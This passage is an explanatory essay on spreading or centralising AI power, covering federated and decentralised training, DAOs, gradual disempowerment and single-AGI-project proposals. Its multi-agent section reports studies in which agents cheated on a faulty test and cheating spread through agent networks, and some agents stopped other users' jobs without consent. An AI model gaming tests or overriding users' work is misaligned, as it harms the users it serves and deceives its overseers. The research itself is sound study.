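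Local models reduce the concentration of computing and make it much harder for one company to collect everyone's questions. Like Otto's notebook, a model the user installs changes only when the user changes it, but Apple or Google can update a model built into a phone's operating system. A local model also has no information about events after its training unless it can search the web, and then the search engine's owner decides what it finds.

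### Federated learning

In federated learning, devices help to train a shared model without handing over their data. Google introduced the method in 2016 and uses it to improve the word suggestions in its phone keyboard. A server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains the model briefly on what its owner has typed, then sends back the changes to the weights but not the text. The server averages the changes, counting phones with more data more heavily:

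new weight = old weight + Σₖ (*nₖ*/*n*) × *changeₖ*

Here *nₖ* is the number of examples on phone *k*, and *n* is the total across all the phones.

Suppose one weight is 0.50. Ana's phone has 100 messages and raises the weight by 0.10, while Ben's has 300 messages and lowers it by 0.02. The average change is (100 × 0.10 − 300 × 0.02)/400 = 0.01, so the new weight is 0.51. The server then sends out the new model, and the process repeats.

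The updates can still give away private information. In 2019, researchers at MIT showed that someone who sees one device's update can sometimes reconstruct the pictures or text it was computed from. Engineers can make this harder by adding random noise to the updates, or by encrypting them so that the server can recover only their sum.

Federated learning leaves the raw data with its owners but combines what is learned from it into one model. In the café chain, it would let headquarters learn from every manager's records without seeing them, which might make central control easier. Google still chooses what its keyboard model learns and who may use it. A group of hospitals could use the same method to train a model they owned jointly, so the effect on ownership depends on who runs the server.

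### Training over the internet

Decentralised training uses distant computers together to train a model that none of their owners could afford to train alone. The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, many chips work on different pieces of text, then average their adjustments after every step so that all copies of the model stay identical. Fast cables make this practical inside a data centre.

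A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at this speed, each exchange of data between machines training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take about eight days. The training would need about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last some 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each computer trains its own copy for many steps before the computers average their accumulated changes, much as the phones do in federated learning. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 5,000 years of communication would shrink to ten. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compresses the exchanges further by sending only the largest changes, rounding them to two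 bits each and saving what is left over for later rounds. This cut the traffic by a factor of more than 146, which would turn ten years into about 25 days. That figure is hypothetical, because the Covenant-72B run exchanged changes every 30 steps instead of every 500.

The drawback of waiting longer between exchanges is that the copies drift apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using connections of 100 megabits a second. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

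| Steps between exchanges | Time spent computing (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74 | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 28.17 |

The DiLoCo paper found only a small loss at 500 steps, but it used a different set-up. The safe interval probably has to be worked out for each run.

### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues released in March 2026, used the most computing of these runs. At least 70 participants contributed over the internet, about 17 at a time. They trained the model for 20 minutes, spent 70 seconds exchanging their changes, and repeated this until it had learned from 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or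 2024.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token. The table compares three training runs with Grok 4's, which Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Calculations | Fraction of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/19,000 |
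| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1/760,000 |

Grok 4 may have taken an unusually large amount of computation to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its recent leading models used no more than 10²⁶ calculations, though a reply to the post suggests that its very best models used more. Covenant-72B used about 0.5 per cent of 10²⁶.

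Covenant's participants each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz, who works on a rival project, puts the cost at about $50 an hour in *Orion-100B* and objects that "almost no one can join". The rival project splits one model across many single chips, so each participant needs much less memory. Orion-100B had more weights than Covenant-72B, but it was a two-day demonstration on 48 chips in five American data centres, and it was not yet open to outsiders.

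Pluralis-8B was closer to the hope of a model that ordinary people build together. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, took part over 40 days, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. For the same computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a data centre would have. Each machine held only one of seven slices of the model, so no participant could take the whole model away or use it without the others.

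These projects spread computing more than decision-making. Covenant's organisers chose the model's design and its training text, and their software scored each contribution and determined which ones counted. Pluralis ran the program that admitted new machines and the services that saved the model's progress.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued from December 2025, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that volunteers and small companies can find enough hardware this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. Growth has also been uneven, as Dendrite Holdings'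 *Teutonic-I 10B* has only 10 billion weights, though it came from the same part of the same computing network as Covenant-72B a few months later.

Large companies can use these methods too. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version from Google, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from companies that link their own distant data centres. Linking data centres lets a company train a larger model than any single site could power. The company still owns all the computing, even when it is spread across a continent.

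### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc, a political programme for technology, in a 2023 essay. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Buterin argued that people find it easier to stay free where defence is easier than attack, as in mountainous Switzerland. He therefore wants societies to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority. His examples include vaccines, secure software, and the Community Notes on X, which appear under misleading posts only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful.

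The programme counters the common argument that only a single powerful authority can protect people from dangerous technology. If clean indoor air stopped most infections, a government would have less reason to track everyone's movements in a pandemic. But it is often hard to know in advance whether a technology will help defenders or attackers more. A program that finds software flaws, for example, helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

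Buterin has also proposed a central safeguard in case defence falls behind. In January 2025 he suggested fitting large AI computers with a chip that would stop them unless three international bodies all renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover every machine or none, so the three bodies could pause AI for everyone but couldn't favour one country or company.

### Plurality in Taiwan

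Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl focus more on who makes decisions. In their 2024 book *Plurality*, they argue for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences without having to become alike.

Taiwan had tried this in 2015, when the arrival of the ride-hailing company Uber set its customers against taxi drivers. A public consultation called vTaiwan used Polis, a program in which people post short statements and vote on one another's. Nobody can reply to a statement, so people have little reason to post insults. Polis groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group. Participants began in opposing camps but gradually wrote statements that both sides could accept. One of the most popular was that the government should use the opportunity to make taxi companies improve their service. The government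 drew on the results when it wrote new rules allowing app-based taxis with licensed drivers. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines, then returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies.

Unlike an AI aggregator, Polis displays each group separately, so a large majority can't hide a minority's disagreement. But the people who took part in 2015 had volunteered, and the government was free to ignore them. Taiwan partly addressed this in 2024 by texting randomly chosen people to invite them to discuss fraudulent online advertisements. About 450 of them met in small online groups, and a law passed that year made platforms check who was paying for advertisements.

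These consultations let many people share in decisions, but they don't spread ownership or computing. They would work just as well on one government server, as long as outsiders could check the votes.

### Personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, promised a different kind of distribution in a July 2025 letter. He wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would know them well and help them pursue their own goals. By contrast, he said, others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally, so that it automates all valuable work and people live on what it produces. He expected people's main computers to become glasses that can see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears.

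Under this plan, a billion people could each use superintelligence for a different purpose, and they might all get different answers. But Meta would still own and train the model and run much of the computing, and it could hold a detailed record of each user's life. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. The letter also said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models since 2023, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through a connection to the company.

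Who owns an AI service matters more than who owns a power station. People can benefit from either without owning it, but unlike an electricity company, an AI company may be able to see its customers' private conversations and influence their opinions.

### How much independence the user gains

Users are most independent when they run a downloaded model on their own computer. No company can close their account, read their conversations or rewrite their system prompt. This protects well against a model's owner who wants to steer everyone at once, because changes to the model would not reach anyone who kept an older copy.

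That independence is weaker on a phone. In most countries, iPhone owners can install apps only from Apple's store, so Apple can block a local assistant or its updates. Laptops are usually more open, and a determined user can replace the operating system.

Users also depend on a few companies for better models. If Moonshot, Amazon and their competitors stopped publishing weights, people would keep the models they had downloaded, but those would fall further behind the newest ones every month. Community training can't yet replace these companies' releases, since its largest run produced a model comparable to one from 2023.

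Dependence on chips is the hardest to escape. Nvidia can't easily take back a chip it has sold, but anyone who wants to train or run larger models needs more chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Even very open projects rely on the chip industry. The Marin project, which publishes its code, experiments and training records, began training a model of 535 billion weights in September 2026. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

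Owning a copy of a model does little to equalise power, because a government or company with a million chips could run far more copies of a better model. Open-weight and local models therefore protect better against an information monopoly than against a small group that uses AI to seize power.

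## Where many separate systems fail, and the case for a single centre

Spreading AI across many owners creates its own dangers. Companies and countries may race each other or exhaust shared resources, and more people may gain dangerous abilities. Power can also become concentrated again in a system designed to spread it, and people can lose influence even if no ruler takes it from them. These dangers are the main reason some people want a single project or authority to control the most powerful AI.

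### Races and shared resources

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 10 (all figures here are invented). Each can test its next model thoroughly or rush it out. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. But each rushed model might cause an accident that damages trust in the whole industry, which lowers each company's expected profit by 2. The table lists A's profit first.

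| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| **A rushes** | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other does, A and B each earn 2 more by rushing. So both rush and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 5 each by testing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who owned both companies would test both models, because that earns a total of 10, while rushing both earns 2.

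The companies could also solve this problem while remaining rivals. A regulator that fined every rushed release more than 2 would make testing the better choice for each company. They might manage without a regulator if they expect to face the same choice every year. Suppose each company tests for as long as the other does, but always rushes once the other has rushed. A company that rushes now earns 7 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 5 every year. Rushing is the better choice only if the chance of the competition continuing for another year is below one in three. But the threat of retaliation won't deter a company that expects to win the race for good, because it expects no later rounds.

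Shared resources create the same temptation. Each farmer gains by putting another cow on a common meadow, but that leaves less grass for the other farmers' cows. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that some communities solve this problem themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pastures as they could feed in winter. The villagers could count each other's cows, but AI companies often can't tell how carefully a rival is testing.

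### One agent for everyone or one each

AI agents face the same kind of problem when they act for several people who share a budget or calendar. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a team of agents, one for each user. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, used up to five models, and normally ran each scenario 20 times. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In one of these scenarios, their jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget allowed 100 million.

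The table gives results for two Claude models in teams whose agents could message each other. In the first two rows, 100 per cent means completing the most valuable set of jobs possible. In the clinic, it means every urgent patient got an appointment in time and every patient who lost a routine appointment got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent (%) | Opus 5, team (%) | Sonnet 5, one agent (%) | Sonnet 5, team (%) |
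|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the remaining setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. When agents shared the computing budget, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so actions that helped the group could harm individual users. When agents arranged meals and trips, they often placed the order before reading their messages. The agent placing the order had been sent the special request in at least 94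 per cent of runs but had read it in no more than 67 per cent.

Simple rules recovered much of the loss. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95.3 per cent, well above the single agent's. For group orders, the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73 per cent succeeded with this rule and 46 per cent without it. Each user still had a separate agent, so the improvement did not require a single decision-maker. But somebody had to set the rule, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared workspaces may have nobody to do that.

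The single agent in the experiment also knew every user's request and had no interests of its own to protect, advantages that a real centre might lack. A company that managed everyone's appointments, for example, might favour customers who paid more.

### Diffused responsibility and copied cheating

Teams can also fail when all the agents have the same goals. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which meant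 that catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a good result on one task is a poor guide to how a team will behave on another.

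Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams kept to their own part and were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

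Group chats, mutual reviews and telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who had the authority to change anyone's work to make the system safe. The original team already had a manager, so having someone at the centre was not enough unless somebody was responsible for the safety of the finished product.

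Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

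Rejecting the cheat was only a partial remedy. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after that to 30 per cent three rounds later. It reached only 12 per cent when planted honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat was recorded as accepted.

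This set-up made cheating unusually attractive, because only code that cheated could pass the test. The habit also didn't always last, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. A network of several models might therefore resist the spread of cheating better, but each of Vaid's networks used only one.

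### From simulated agents to societies

Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose routes after receiving the same traffic warning. Of 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did. The paper attributes this to identical models reacting to a shared forecast in the same way, while people's reactions vary.

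Even a meaningless difference between agents can help them share resources. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to divide their requests between two services. With two of the models tested, groups wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one.

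The agent studies are better evidence about networks of similar AI agents than about human societies, because people have reputations to protect, can take each other to court, and often remember who cheated them. But people also show diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists documented in the 1960s, and they break rules more readily when they see others doing so. If most people let copies of a few models book their appointments and spend their money, society will resemble these experiments more closely.

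### How power gathers again

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are groups that manage money or software by voting with digital tokens. They record their rules and many of their votes on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Usually each token carries one vote, and holders can delegate their votes.

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined delegation in 52 of these groups. In the median group, the largest delegate controlled about 42 per cent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest controlled about 98 per cent. In about two-thirds of the groups where the researchers could check, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the quorum, the minimum needed for a valid decision. These figures show how few people could make a decision, though they don't prove that any delegate has abused that position.

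Some of the concentration comes from rules with sensible purposes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 groups with large treasuries. Many require voters to register, which helps keep the group's own unsold tokens out of the vote. Some also make voters lock up their tokens for a time, so they have a stake in the group's future. But each extra step discourages some people from voting. In 32 of the 36 groups that required registration, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens.

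Insiders and wealthy buyers can decide votes in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) found that in about a fifth of DAOs, people who helped run the group had decided at least one proposal by themselves. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites an average turnout of 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. It also describes how an investor known as Humpy bought enough tokens in 2024 to pass a proposal sending part of the lending service Compound's reserves to a vault that Humpy controlled.

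Anyone can buy votes in most decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), so they are poor evidence about bodies that give each person one vote. But low turnout can affect both kinds of organisation. Most members have little reason to study every proposal, so the few who do will have more influence. DAOs also show that spreading computing across thousands of machines does not by itself spread decision-making.

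### Losing influence without a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without a coup or a machine rebellion. In the paper's account, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of US economic output. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this bargaining power, even if they kept the vote.

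Nobody has to intend this result. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that uses AI to make decisions faster, and a country may automate its army because it expects its rivals to do so. Individuals may prefer an AI teacher or companion for good reasons. Giving everyone a personal AI would not stop this process, because each person could still gain by handing over a little more control.

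Kulveit and colleagues warn that a remedy in one part of society can weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But they would depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Norway remained democratic after growing rich from oil, which suggests that this outcome isn't inevitable, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

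In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened can organise, change how they vote and refuse to use a technology. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, which makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely. But resistance would probably have to come early, because a strike loses its force once machines can do the strikers' jobs.

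### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a much stronger central authority. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or a mixed blessing, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his threshold for devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

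The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Bostrom's thought experiment about a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In such a world, the number of people matters more than the character of the typical person. If *N* people can make the weapon, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is:

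1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*

That is 0.1 per cent a year with a thousand people and 63 per cent with a million. An AI that could guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus would increase *N*, especially if its weights were public.

Bostrom proposed two main remedies to address threats from both individuals and governments. The first was policing good enough to stop almost anyone from using the weapon, and he imagined everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. The second was an effective global authority that would stop countries from racing each other into a disaster none of them wanted. He presented the hypothesis as an open question and recognised that such surveillance could help a tyrant.

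The argument for a single centre is strongest if a black ball exists and defence against it is impossible. The defensive technologies that Buterin favours would weaken the argument, but nobody can be sure they will be ready in time.

### Proposals for a single AI project

Some proposals would centralise the development of the most powerful AI without putting the whole world under one authority. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) considers a project that several governments would sponsor and oversee. He tentatively thinks it is feasible and desirable. He is more confident that people should work out a good design in advance, in case a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to try one.

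Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government, which makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic countries to run the project under an interim arrangement with a time limit. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so nobody could buy up votes as investors can to take over a DAO. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would not later violate their sovereignty. However, the time limit would be hard to enforce, because when it expired the members might control the most powerful technology in the world.

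In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a narrower proposal, to merge the leading Western AGI projects. A merger could reduce racing between the projects, pool their chips and perhaps make their models harder to steal. But a single project might become bureaucratic and less inventive, and fewer outsiders might have access to good AI. They conclude that the merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, although they are very uncertain. They prefer measures that would help with either one project or several, such as research on better security.

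### Failure, capture and secrecy

Whether one project is safer depends on how many have to fail to cause a disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that each project has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under a dictator's control or building an AI that nobody can correct. With ten projects, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 65 per cent. If one failure is enough to devastate the world, a single project is much safer. But if the successful projects could contain the failed ones, disaster would require all ten to fail, which has a one in ten billion chance.

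The second figure is far too optimistic for real projects, which copy each other's methods and may share the same flaws. Containment also takes time, and a project that got far enough ahead might leave its rivals no time to respond. Still, if there is only one project and it fails, no other project can expose or resist it, and anyone planning an AI-enabled coup has only one organisation to take over.

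Cadell Last, who has written about the global brain, argues that fear of superintelligence can itself lead to secret control by an elite. If people believe a technology is too dangerous for the public, they may leave it to a small group of experts and officials who claim to be protecting everyone.

The American atomic bomb project fits this pattern. Fear of a German bomb helped start it, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Secrecy kept most of Congress and the public from debating the bomb, but Soviet spies still got in. In 1946, however, Congress voted to put atomic energy under a civilian commission, so secret control did not have to be permanent. Last's argument is a good reason to decide, before a secret project begins, who may inspect it and who can shut it down. It doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that all secrecy is wrong,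 since publishing instructions for a deadly virus would be reckless.

### Central limits and divided power

A central authority can set limits without owning or running everything. In the example of the two AI companies, a fine was enough to make both test their models. Buterin's proposed chip for pausing large AI computers would set another such limit.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues for a broader system of checks and balances. It would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, because AI systems already help decide who gets a loan or a job interview and what information people see. It doesn't claim that AI is conscious or deserves legal rights. The framework covers five kinds of power: economic power, physical power, formal authority, influence over what people know, and influence over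 the stories they tell. As in a federal constitution, no single body would hold all the authority, and each of the four actors would help check the others.

This would let a society respond to an AI system's influence without waiting to prove that a particular person had suffered harm. But most AI systems act for the companies that own them, and treating the system as a separate actor could make it easier for those companies to blame the machine for their own decisions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach depends on the institutions of liberal democracies, so it offers little protection against a dictatorship that leads in AI.

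The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that a common limit can work among many independent countries and companies. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer but left manufacturers free to compete over substitutes. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had risen, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. A limit on AI would be harder to enforce, because a secretly trained model leaves no trace in the air. Inspectors could look for the large data centres that train the most powerful models, but would have much more trouble finding a stolen copy of a model.
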